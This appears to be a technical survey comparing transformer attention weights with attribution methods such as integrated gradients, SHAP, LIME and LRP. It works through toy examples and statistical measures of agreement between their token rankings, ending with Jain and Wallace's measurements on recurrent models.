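# Comparing attention weights with attribution scores as explanations of transformer predictions

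## Attention weights and attribution scores

A transformer is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers. When a transformer makes a prediction, such as that a film review is positive, people often want to know which tokens it relied on. They commonly look at attention weights or attribution scores. The model's attention mechanism produces attention weights, which control how heavily the model draws on each token as it processes the text. Attribution scores come from methods that researchers designed to rate the importance of each input token. Both can be used to rank the tokens, but the two rankings often differ, and interpreting the difference takes some care.

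### How one attention head works

The mechanism works as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token by a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, the part that moves information between tokens is the attention head. A head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every token $j$, which gives one raw score per token. It divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and would push the next step to extremes. That next step is the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides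 each by their total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$. Attention weights are never negative, and for each position they sum to one over all tokens. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, so its output at position $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. A large weight on a value vector close to zero therefore adds very little to the output.

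### From an array of weights to one score per token

A transformer stacks several layers, each with several heads that compute attention in parallel using different learned matrices. In the original model of Vaswani and colleagues, the encoder (the half that reads the input) had six layers of eight heads. For a text of $n$ tokens, each head produces an $n \times n$ matrix, with a row for each position that receives an update and a column for each token it draws on. A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads therefore yields an $L \times H \times n \times n$ array. For a sentence of 20 tokens, the original encoder produces 19,200 weights, while an explanation needs only 20 numbers, one per token.

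A transformer's attention weights therefore have to be reduced to one per token, and the model does not determine how. This problem hardly arose in the early debate about attention as explanation. As Bastings and Filippova recount in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), that debate mostly concerned text classifiers built on LSTMs, an older kind of network, with a single attention mechanism that gave each token one weight.

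Getting scores from a transformer's attention matrix requires choosing a row. BERT-style classifiers add a special classification token to the input and base the prediction on its final vector, so that token's row is the natural choice. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses that row in one of its methods, after multiplying every attention matrix by the positive part of a gradient and averaging over all layers and heads. A model that generates text predicts the next token from the last position, so the method in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) starts from the attention output at that position. Any list of $n$ scores produced in such ways counts as an attention-based explanation, whether or not it also uses parts of the model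 other than the attention weights.

Each column of the attention array corresponds to a single input token only in the first layer. In higher layers, as Bastings and Filippova point out, the vector at each position may already contain information from other tokens, so a weight on the position of "film" is partly a weight on the words around it. The raw weights are also not specific to any output. A classifier computes them once for a given input, so they are the same whether one wants to explain a high score for "positive" or a low score for "negative".

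### What the attribution methods measure

Attribution methods start from one output number, usually the logit $f_c(x)$, which is the model's score for class $c$ on input $x$ before conversion to a probability. In a text generator, this is the logit of the next token.

A toy model helps distinguish the methods. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. If the network scores sentiment, and "superb" and "moving" each add 1 to the sum, a review with both words scores 1 and would still score 1 if either word were removed.

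The attribution score that takes the least computation comes from the gradient of $f_c$ with respect to a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if the embedding shifted by a tiny amount, and its length is the token's score. This score is usually called saliency, although some writers use the word for attribution methods in general. In the toy model, saliency is zero for both words because the output is at its maximum and a tiny change to either input leaves it there.

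A token can have a steep gradient and still contribute little. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. But if the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the result and the second for only $10,000. Gradient times input captures this by multiplying each gradient by its input, which for a token means taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. For a linear model like this one, the result is exact. The method doesn't help with the toy sentiment model, where one of the two factors is zero and so the product is also zero.

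Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with such flat regions. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as embeddings of all zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

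$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy model, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, until both inputs reach 0.5, and 0 for the second half, so each word scores 0.5. The sum of the scores, 1, equals $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

Integrated gradients scores depend a good deal on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where two baselines give different but valid scores. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives half the credit to each input. From (1, 0), it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changed.

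Leave-one-out deletes or masks one token, runs the model again and records how much the output changes, so it needs no gradients. This is probably the most literal measure of how much a token mattered, but it fails when tokens are redundant. Deleting only "superb" or only "moving" changes nothing because the other word is still there, so both words score zero, even though deleting both would take the output from 1 to 0.

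LIME and SHAP avoid this problem by deleting tokens in combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which removes random subsets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, weighting versions close to the original text most heavily. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A token's score is the change in the model's expected output when that token is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the tokens. In the toy model (with absent words set to zero), whichever word is added first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5.

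Two further methods send scores backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the output score, splits it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the input. The method preserves the total, so in *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text, the relevance in every layer sums to the prediction score. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences between the network's activations on the actual input and on a reference input. It measures something close to what integrated gradients measures, and it also gives 0.5 to each word.

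The common "epsilon" variant of LRP gives both words in the toy model a score of zero and assigns the credit to the network's constant terms. This is because the toy model's only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, and Ancona and colleagues proved that in such networks this variant gives the same scores as gradient times input.

| Method | What the score measures | Score for each word in the toy model | Computation |
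|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (gradient) | Local sensitivity | 0 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | Contribution, by a linear estimate | 0 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution relative to a baseline | 0.5 | Typically 20 to 300 gradient calls |
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing one token | 0 | $n + 1$ forward passes |
| LIME | Average effect of presence near this input | Equal and positive; size depends on the weighting | Many forward passes on altered inputs |
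| SHAP | Average effect over all orders of arrival | 0.5 | Grows exponentially with $n$ if exact; sampling in practice |
| DeepLIFT | Contribution relative to a reference | 0.5 | Forward passes for input and reference, one backward pass |
| LRP (epsilon variant) | Share of the output score | 0 | One forward and one modified backward pass |

For the same one-line model, four methods give the two words no credit and four give them equal positive credit, and every score is correct by its own definition. There is therefore no single "attribution" score to compare attention with. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience paper, makes the same point with the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$. At (0, 0) the slope is 1 in $X_1$ and 0 in $X_2$, so only $X_1$ matters for sensitivity. But $\sin(0)$ is 0 and $\cos(0)$ is 1, so the second term contributes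 the whole output. Sensitivity is also measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output.

Most attribution scores also carry a sign. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and "no fatigue" counts against it. An attention weight cannot express this. A token with a large weight may have pushed the prediction either way. (Saliency has the same limitation, since the length of a gradient is never negative.)

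### Faithfulness and plausibility

When two rankings differ, it is risky to prefer the one that looks more sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because plausible highlights would accompany correct predictions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any other kind.

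People therefore cannot test faithfulness by looking at highlights, though in practice it is easily confused with plausibility. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, applied integrated gradients, SHAP and attention rollout (a way to trace attention back through the layers) to one sentiment classifier. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Rollout favoured punctuation, stopwords and the classification token, and Kancharla judged it the less faithful of the two. Kancharla based this judgement on inspecting whether the highlighted tokens plausibly influence the prediction, which mostly provides evidence about plausibility. If the classifier gathers information at punctuation marks, rollout's ranking could be the more accurate one, even though it looks odd.

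Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation loses information by simplifying the model. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They also want attention tested in the same way as other explanation methods, because they think the common claim that it is inherently interpretable still needs checking.

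### Why compare the two

Vaswani and colleagues suggested that more interpretable models might be a side benefit of attention. Attention weights are appealing as explanations largely because the model already computes them in its forward pass, while every attribution method needs at least one further pass and some need hundreds. If both ranked the inputs the same way, there would be little reason to compute attribution scores. In 2019, however, researchers reported that attention often correlates only weakly with gradient-based scores, and the debate over attention as explanation has continued since.

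Bastings and Filippova think the argument is somewhat beside the point. If the goal is to find the tokens that mattered most, they see no reason to prefer attention over methods designed for that purpose, which typically cover the whole computation from input to output. Using attention also saves little effort, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradient scores, because anyone who trusts those scores as the standard could simply use them. This is a good objection to attention as an easy substitute, but a weaker defence of attribution, because attribution methods can differ widely from one another on a model with two inputs. Eggen and colleagues view attention more favourably. They accept that the weights do not directly determine the output, but argue that an explanation should use mechanisms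 known to be central to the model.

People offer both attention weights and attribution scores as explanations of the same prediction, and comparing them raises three questions. How should we measure agreement when only the attribution scores have signs? Does agreement increase after averaging over heads, tracing attention through the layers, or adding the parts of the model that the weights leave out? And when the two agree only in part, what can we conclude about what the model used?

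## How agreement is measured

Attention and attribution each give every token a score, and a measure of agreement reduces the two lists of scores to a single number. There are at least a dozen such measures, and for the same two lists, one can be near its maximum while another is well below zero. An agreement score therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it and what two unrelated lists would have scored.

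### Correlations over all tokens

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, made up a small example of this. Two methods, A and B, score the words of a short film review:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .01 | .02 | .03 | .04 | .05 | .06 | 1.00 |
| B | .06 | .05 | .04 | .03 | .02 | .01 | .80 |

Both methods give by far the highest score to "great". Among the other six words, B's order is the exact reverse of A's.

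Kendall's tau compares the lists one pair of tokens at a time. A pair is concordant if both lists put the two tokens in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ tokens,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Seven words make 21 pairs. The two rankings order the six pairs that include "great" the same way and the other 15 in opposite ways, so tau is (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43.

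Ties complicate the calculation, and some attribution methods produce many of them. Leave-one-out, for example, can give many tokens a score of exactly zero. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so with the formula above even two identical lists fall short of 1 if they contain ties. A variant called tau-b corrects the denominator:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_A)(N - T_B)}}$$

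Here $N$ is the total number of pairs, and $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each list. The uncorrected version, tau-a, equals the average tau over all ways of breaking the ties. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that tau-a is for checking a ranking against a reference, while tau-b is for comparing two rankings without a reference. Nobody knows in advance whether attention or attribution is right, so tau-b is usually the better choice here.

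Breaking ties by an arbitrary rule is riskier. Corsi and Urbano found that ordering tied documents by ID in search engine rankings inflated similarity, because the tied documents then appeared in the same order in both lists. Ordering tied tokens by position in the text would do the same. Suppose one method gives a nonzero score only to "great" and another only to "movie". Tau-b is −0.17, but if the zeros are ranked by position, tau becomes +0.14.

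Spearman's rho replaces the scores in each list by their ranks and then takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. Tied tokens get the average of the ranks they span. Without ties, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s two ranks. In the example the differences are 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 0, their squares add up to 70, and rho is −0.25. Because of the squaring, a few tokens that move a long way can outweigh many that barely move. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), which compares rankings of training documents, rejects rho partly for this reason: in a long list, the large differences among low-ranked items dominate the result.

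Pearson's r uses the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the mean scores. For the seven words, r is 0.99.

Jukić and colleagues use this example to argue for Pearson's r. Both methods separate the one important word from the six unimportant ones, and tau is negative only because tiny differences among the six change their ranks. This criticism of rank measures is fair because most tokens in most texts matter little. Most pairs therefore consist of two unimportant tokens, and noise can easily determine their order.

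But Pearson's r is just as awkward in this example, because "great" alone supplies about 86% of the sum in its numerator. Without that word, r for the remaining six is exactly −1. Pearson's r also assumes a straight-line relation, and there is no particular reason to expect one between attribution scores and attention weights, since the weights come from an exponential function. Taking logarithms of both lists lowers r from 0.99 to 0.66 but leaves the ranks, and therefore tau and rho, unchanged. A high r may therefore show only that both methods picked the same outlier, so it is worth recomputing r without the highest-scoring token.

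Jukić and colleagues also report that r was consistently higher than tau on real models, and take this as a sign that r is the better estimate. This is weaker evidence than the example, since r tends to be higher than tau on the same data even without outliers. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tried all three coefficients and got similar results with each, but they share the worry about ranks. In one review, nearly all their methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau between methods was 0.01. They recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations.

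Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had used tau in the experiments that started much of the debate, and they conceded that irrelevant tokens may add noise to it. They argued that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two methods correlated with each other better than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average. This argument works if unimportant tokens add equal noise to every comparison, which seems doubtful. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a change in a token, so they might well rank even the unimportant tokens similarly.

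### Comparing the scores as distributions

Attention weights from one head sum to one, so they can be treated as a probability distribution over tokens. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two such distributions, $P$ and $Q$, by measuring how far each is from their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for distributions with no token in common. Jain and Wallace used it to compare a model's attention weights with altered weights. To use it on attribution scores, one first takes their absolute values and divides each by the total. In the seven-word example, "great" then has a share of 0.83 under A and 0.79 under B, and the divergence is 0.025, close to perfect agreement. The measure is useful for checking whether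 two methods divide importance in the same proportions. It is a poor guide to order, because two nearly uniform lists have a divergence close to zero even if one ranks the tokens in reverse.

Cosine similarity is more misleading. It is calculated like Pearson's r but without subtracting the means, so two lists of positive numbers look similar whatever their order. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention with saliency on 10,000 images and found a cosine similarity above 0.7 for most of them, but a Kendall correlation of only about 0.05. The high cosine similarity is therefore probably not evidence that attention and saliency agree.

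A small distance between two sets of scores can also hide a change in which features rank highest. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and input. They found that the Euclidean distance between two runs could make the explanations look stable even when the top-ranked features had changed.

### Agreement at the top of the list

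People who use explanations mostly look at the highest-scoring features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them called the set of top features the most critical piece of information. They typically looked at the top five to ten. Of the 25, 24 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, which is a reason not to measure agreement with raw scores.

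Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Let $S$ be the set of tokens that appear in the top $k$ of both lists, where the top $k$ are the tokens with the largest scores in absolute value. The measures are:

- feature agreement, $|S|/k$, which is the same as top-k overlap;
- rank agreement, the number of tokens in $S$ that have the same rank in both lists, divided by $k$;
- sign agreement, the number of tokens in $S$ that have the same sign in both lists, divided by $k$;
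- signed-rank agreement, the number of tokens in $S$ with the same rank and the same sign, divided by $k$;
- pairwise rank agreement, the share of all pairs in a chosen set of tokens that both lists put in the same order.

In the seven-word example, feature agreement is 1 for $k=1$. For $k=3$, A's top tokens are "great", "is" and "Rashomon", and B's are "great", "The" and "old". Only "great" is in both lists, so feature agreement is 1/3. Rank, sign and signed-rank agreement are also 1/3, because "great" comes first in both lists and all the scores are positive. Pairwise rank agreement over all seven words is 6/21, or 0.29.

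Sign agreement and signed-rank agreement are useful for comparing two attribution methods, but they make little sense for attention. Every attention weight is positive, so sign agreement would only count how many of the shared tokens have positive attribution scores.

Some studies replace feature agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number that appear in either top $k$. For the top three words above, this gives 1/5 instead of 1/3, so readers shouldn't compare one paper's Jaccard index with another's feature agreement. *MCIR* (2026), which presents an explanation method for data with dependent features, uses the Jaccard index for the top of the list and tau-b for the whole ranking, and reports the two separately. Separate reporting seems sensible, because a combined number would hide a case like the seven-word one.

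Jain and Wallace thought that attention might agree with attribution on the top tokens only, but saw no obvious way to choose $k$. Rank-biased overlap avoids a sharp cut-off. It takes the overlap $A_d$ of the top $d$ tokens at every depth $d$ and averages these overlaps, with weights that shrink at each step by a factor $p$ between 0 and 1. For two complete rankings of the same $n$ tokens, Hwang and colleagues write it as

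$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{\,d-1} A_d + p^{\,n}$$

A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few tokens. In the example, the overlaps from depth 1 to depth 7 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 3/5, 5/6 and 1. Hwang and colleagues set $p$ to $1 - 1/n$, which is 6/7 here and gives a weighted overlap of 0.76.

A correlation can also be weighted towards the top. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) uses a Kendall correlation weighted by the attention scores, so that errors among positions with very little attention have little effect. The drawback is that the attention scores being tested also determine how much each token counts. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity* includes another useful variant, which checks whether the top $m$ items of one list are among the top $M$ of the other, with $M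 > m$. This would suit cases where attention concentrates on two tokens and an attribution method spreads its scores over ten, including those two.

### What unrelated lists would score

Unrelated lists score zero on average on tau, rho and r, but other measures have different baselines. If two methods rank $n$ tokens independently, their expected top-k overlap is $k/n$. In the example, this is 3/7 for the top three, so the observed 1/3 is slightly below chance. Rank agreement has a much lower baseline, $1/n$ for every $k$. Using the top 11 tokens of news texts with about 44 tokens, Krishna and colleagues found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of attribution methods and described the disagreement as severe. Unrelated methods would have averaged about 0.02, so some of the weak agreement may not have been due to chance.

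Rank-biased overlap can be high even for random rankings. With $p$ at 6/7, two random rankings of seven words average 0.66, so the 0.76 above is hardly impressive. Lowering $p$ to 0.5 barely changes the score for the same two lists, to 0.73, but cuts the random average to 0.28, which makes their agreement look much stronger.

| Measure | Seven-word example | Average for unrelated lists | Question it suits |
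|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | −0.43 | 0 | Do the methods order all tokens alike? |
| Spearman's rho | −0.25 | 0 | The same, when large moves should count most |
| Pearson's r | 0.99 | 0 | Do the same tokens get unusually large scores? |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.025 (0 is identical) | About 0.4 | Do the methods divide up importance in the same proportions? |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 6/7$ | 0.76 | 0.66 | Do the rankings match, above all near the top? |
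| Feature agreement, $k = 3$ | 0.33 | 0.43 | Would a reader see the same tokens highlighted? |
| Rank agreement, $k = 3$ | 0.33 | 0.14 | Would those tokens come in the same places? |
| Sign agreement, $k = 3$ | 0.33 | 0.43 (all scores positive) | Do two attribution methods agree on direction? |
| Signed-rank agreement, $k = 3$ | 0.33 | 0.14 (all scores positive) | Do they agree on both place and direction? |
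| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.29 | 0.50 | Do the methods agree on which of two chosen tokens matters more? |

Chance also produces some spread around these averages. If two rankings without ties are independent, tau has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

For seven tokens this is 0.32, so the example's −0.43 is well within the range of chance. It is 0.17 for 19 tokens and 0.05 for 179 tokens, the average text lengths in SST and IMDB, two film review datasets that Jain and Wallace used. By the usual 5% criterion, tau has to exceed roughly 0.33 to be significant in an average SST sentence, but only 0.10 in an average IMDB review. In clinical notes of about 2,200 tokens, 0.03 is enough.

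The share of texts with a significant correlation therefore depends largely on text length, as Jain and Wallace note. The mean tau between attention and gradients was just under 0.4 on both film datasets, but the correlation was significant in fewer than 60% of the SST sentences and in nearly all of the longer IMDB reviews. Averaging over many texts can also make a weak correlation significant. Over 500 texts of 19 tokens, the mean tau of unrelated lists has a standard deviation below 0.01, so even a mean of 0.03 would be significant, though too weak to be of interest.

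The textbook significance test for Pearson's r can be badly misleading when one token dominates. For the seven words, it puts the probability of an r as high as 0.99 arising by chance far below one in a thousand. But if B's seven scores are shuffled at random among the words, the 0.80 lands on "great" one time in seven, and r is then always at least 0.99. Shuffling one list many times and recomputing the measure each time is safer than using a formula that makes assumptions about how the scores are distributed, and it works for every measure in the table.

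Beating a shuffled list is weak evidence that two methods agree about a particular prediction. Both may give low scores to words such as "the" and "of" in every text, which alone would raise tau above zero. Shuffling scores only among words of the same kind would be a stricter comparison.

Repeated runs of a method that uses random sampling do not fully agree, which limits how closely attention can be expected to match any one of them. Hwang and colleagues describe a rejected loan application for which two runs of SHAP, on the same model and input, had no top-three features in common. A disagreement between attention and one run of SHAP is therefore easier to interpret when the agreement between two SHAP runs is also known. Hwang and colleagues also compare the differences between runs with random reference models. One splits a fixed total of importance at random among the features, and another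 randomly perturbs a shared ranking.

### Choices made before the measure is applied

Before computing a correlation, researchers have to decide what to include in the lists of attention weights and attribution scores. These decisions can affect the result as much as the choice of measure, and papers don't always report them.

Measured agreement can depend on whether the attribution scores keep their signs. Suppose a model gives the words "not", "good" and "film" attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their attribution scores towards "positive" are −0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. With signs, "not" has the lowest attribution score and tau is −0.33, but with absolute values it has the highest and tau is 1. Absolute values usually give a fairer comparison because attention weights are never negative. Jain and Wallace used absolute gradients, and Krishna and colleagues also selected top features by absolute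 value. Signed scores make sense for testing whether high attention weights mark evidence *for* the predicted class.

Spearman and Pearson correlations can contradict each other when one is computed on absolute values and the other on signed scores. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) show two sets of scores with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 on absolute values and a Pearson correlation of −0.83 on signed scores. The two sets have identical magnitudes, so the contradiction comes entirely from the signs. The researchers also give an example with a Pearson correlation of 1 and a low Spearman correlation. They wanted to train models whose explanations agree, and they included both coefficients in the training objective because either one alone can miss agreement that people would recognise.

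Researchers also have to decide whether to include special tokens and punctuation. Besides the classification token, BERT-style models add separator tokens between or after sentences, and all of these can receive a lot of attention. Suppose the seven-word sentence also has a separator to which A gives 0.90 and B gives 0. Pearson's r falls from 0.99 to 0.66 and tau from −0.43 to −0.50. If both methods instead give the separator zero, r stays at 0.99 but tau rises to −0.07, because the new token comes last in both lists and adds seven concordant pairs. Leaving such tokens out makes sense if the question is which words mattered. If the question is what the model used, removing them could hide a real difference between the methods. It's probably best to report agreement both with and without them. Researchers who remove tokens should also say whether they rescaled the remaining attention weights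 to sum to one, although for a single text this affects only measures that use the raw size of the scores.

Most transformers split rare words into pieces, so "Rashomon" might become three tokens. Jukić and colleagues score each piece separately, which gives long or unusual words more influence on a correlation. Piece scores can instead be merged into one word score, for example by summing or averaging them. If each of the three pieces scores 0.03, their sum is 0.09 and their mean is 0.03. Under method A, using the mean instead of the sum would move "Rashomon" from second place to a tie for fourth. Summing is natural for attention weights, and for integrated gradients and SHAP, whose scores add up to a difference in output. It is harder to justify for gradient lengths. With signed scores, the order of operations also matters. Pieces scoring +0.4 and −0.3 give 0.1 if they are added first,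 but 0.7 if their absolute values are taken first.

In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) combined token scores into sentence scores before applying several of the measures of Krishna and colleagues to news articles. They split the text at full stops, so they first replaced those in decimals, initials, and web and email addresses with placeholders. Sentence scores may be easier for readers to use, but an article has far fewer sentences than tokens, so the top-$k$ overlap expected by chance is higher for the same $k$.

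Top-k measures also require a value for $k$. Using the same number for every text makes scores hard to compare, because chance overlap depends on length. With $k=5$, it is 26% for a text of 19 tokens and 3% for one of 179. Setting $k$ to a fixed share of the length, such as a quarter, keeps the chance level constant. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) points out that a $k$ that is too low leaves out important tokens, while one that is too high adds unimportant tokens and artificially raises agreement. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which examined models that read database tables, found that most of the methods it compared agreed more as $k$ grew, though chance alone would produce some of that increase.

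*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) uses the scores to set $k$. Its rule selects every token that scores higher than both its neighbours and the sentence average. In the seven-word example, the rule would select only "great" under both methods, so the two would agree perfectly (assuming the last word has to outscore only its one neighbour). The paper compares six attribution methods on sentence pairs averaging 21 tokens. The rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators had highlighted about four.

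For gradient times input, the dynamic rule improved agreement by 0.10 over a fixed $k$ of 1, but by only 0.01 over a fixed $k$ of 5. Much of the gain may therefore come from selecting more tokens. Kamp and colleagues measure agreement as the share of methods that selected a token, averaged over all tokens that at least one method selected. With two methods, this score can never be lower than 0.5, even if they have no token in common. The dynamic rule also ignores tokens with strongly negative scores, because it selects tokens with high scores.

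The last decision is how to combine many texts. Neely and colleagues computed tau for each text and averaged the results, which is still common practice. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), for instance, computes rho, tau and rank-biased overlap for each test case before averaging. The alternative is to pool all tokens from all texts and compute one correlation, but this gives long texts more influence and can show agreement that doesn't exist within the individual texts. Attention weights sum to one, so they are smaller on average in longer texts, and Kamp and colleagues note that attribution scores also tend to shrink with length. Suppose one text has 10 tokens and another has 40, with a tau of zero within each. If both methods score every token in the short text higher than every token in the long one, the pooled tau is 0.33, entirely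 because of the difference in length.

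## How closely attention and attribution methods agree in practice

Kendall's tau between attention weights and attribution scores, computed over all the tokens of a text, is usually between 0 and 0.5. On transformers, attribution methods often agree with one another no better, so these low values are weaker evidence against attention than they seem.

### Recurrent models with a single attention mechanism

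Jain and Wallace made the first large set of measurements, on recurrent networks. Their main model, a BiLSTM, reads a text in both directions and produces a vector, called the hidden state, for each word. A single attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight, and the classifier takes the weighted sum as input.

They compared the attention weights with two attribution scores. The first was the absolute gradient for each word, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out, with the change in the prediction measured by total variation distance. For two classes, this distance is the change in the predicted probability.

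In the conference version of the paper, the mean values of tau on some of the datasets were as follows (a range covers the means for different classes):

| Dataset and task | Average length in tokens | BiLSTM, gradient | Share of texts with significant tau (gradient) | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Encoder without context, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment of film review sentences | 19 | 0.34 to 0.36 | 48 to 49% | 0.27 to 0.32 | 0.60 to 0.61 |
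| IMDB, sentiment of whole film reviews | 179 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 100% | 0.34 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.07 to 0.21 | 37 to 61% | 0.06 to 0.20 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| Diabetes, diagnosis from clinical notes | 1,858 | 0.40 to 0.42 | 100% | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 14 | 0.31 to 0.33 | 36 to 38% | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| CNN, questions about news articles | 761 | 0.24 | 99% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
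| bAbI-2, questions that require two facts | 67 | −0.02 | 27% | −0.01 | 0.68 |

Agreement varied a good deal between texts, which the means don't show. On SST, tau had a standard deviation of 0.21, but much of that variation is probably noise, since two unrelated rankings of 19 words already give 0.17. On 20 Newsgroups, the standard deviation was about 0.2, while chance would give only about 0.06 for a post of average length, so attention seems to match the gradient fairly well in some posts and not at all in others. On bAbI-2, the mean is almost exactly what unrelated rankings would give, yet 27% of the stories had a significant correlation, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Attention probably agreed with the gradient in some stories and was negatively correlated with it in others.

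Agreement was somewhat better where a few words nearly determine the label. In tweets about adverse drug reactions, tau between attention and leave-one-out scores was 0.44 for the positive class and 0.29 for the negative class. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are reliable signs of a reaction, so every method ranks them highly.

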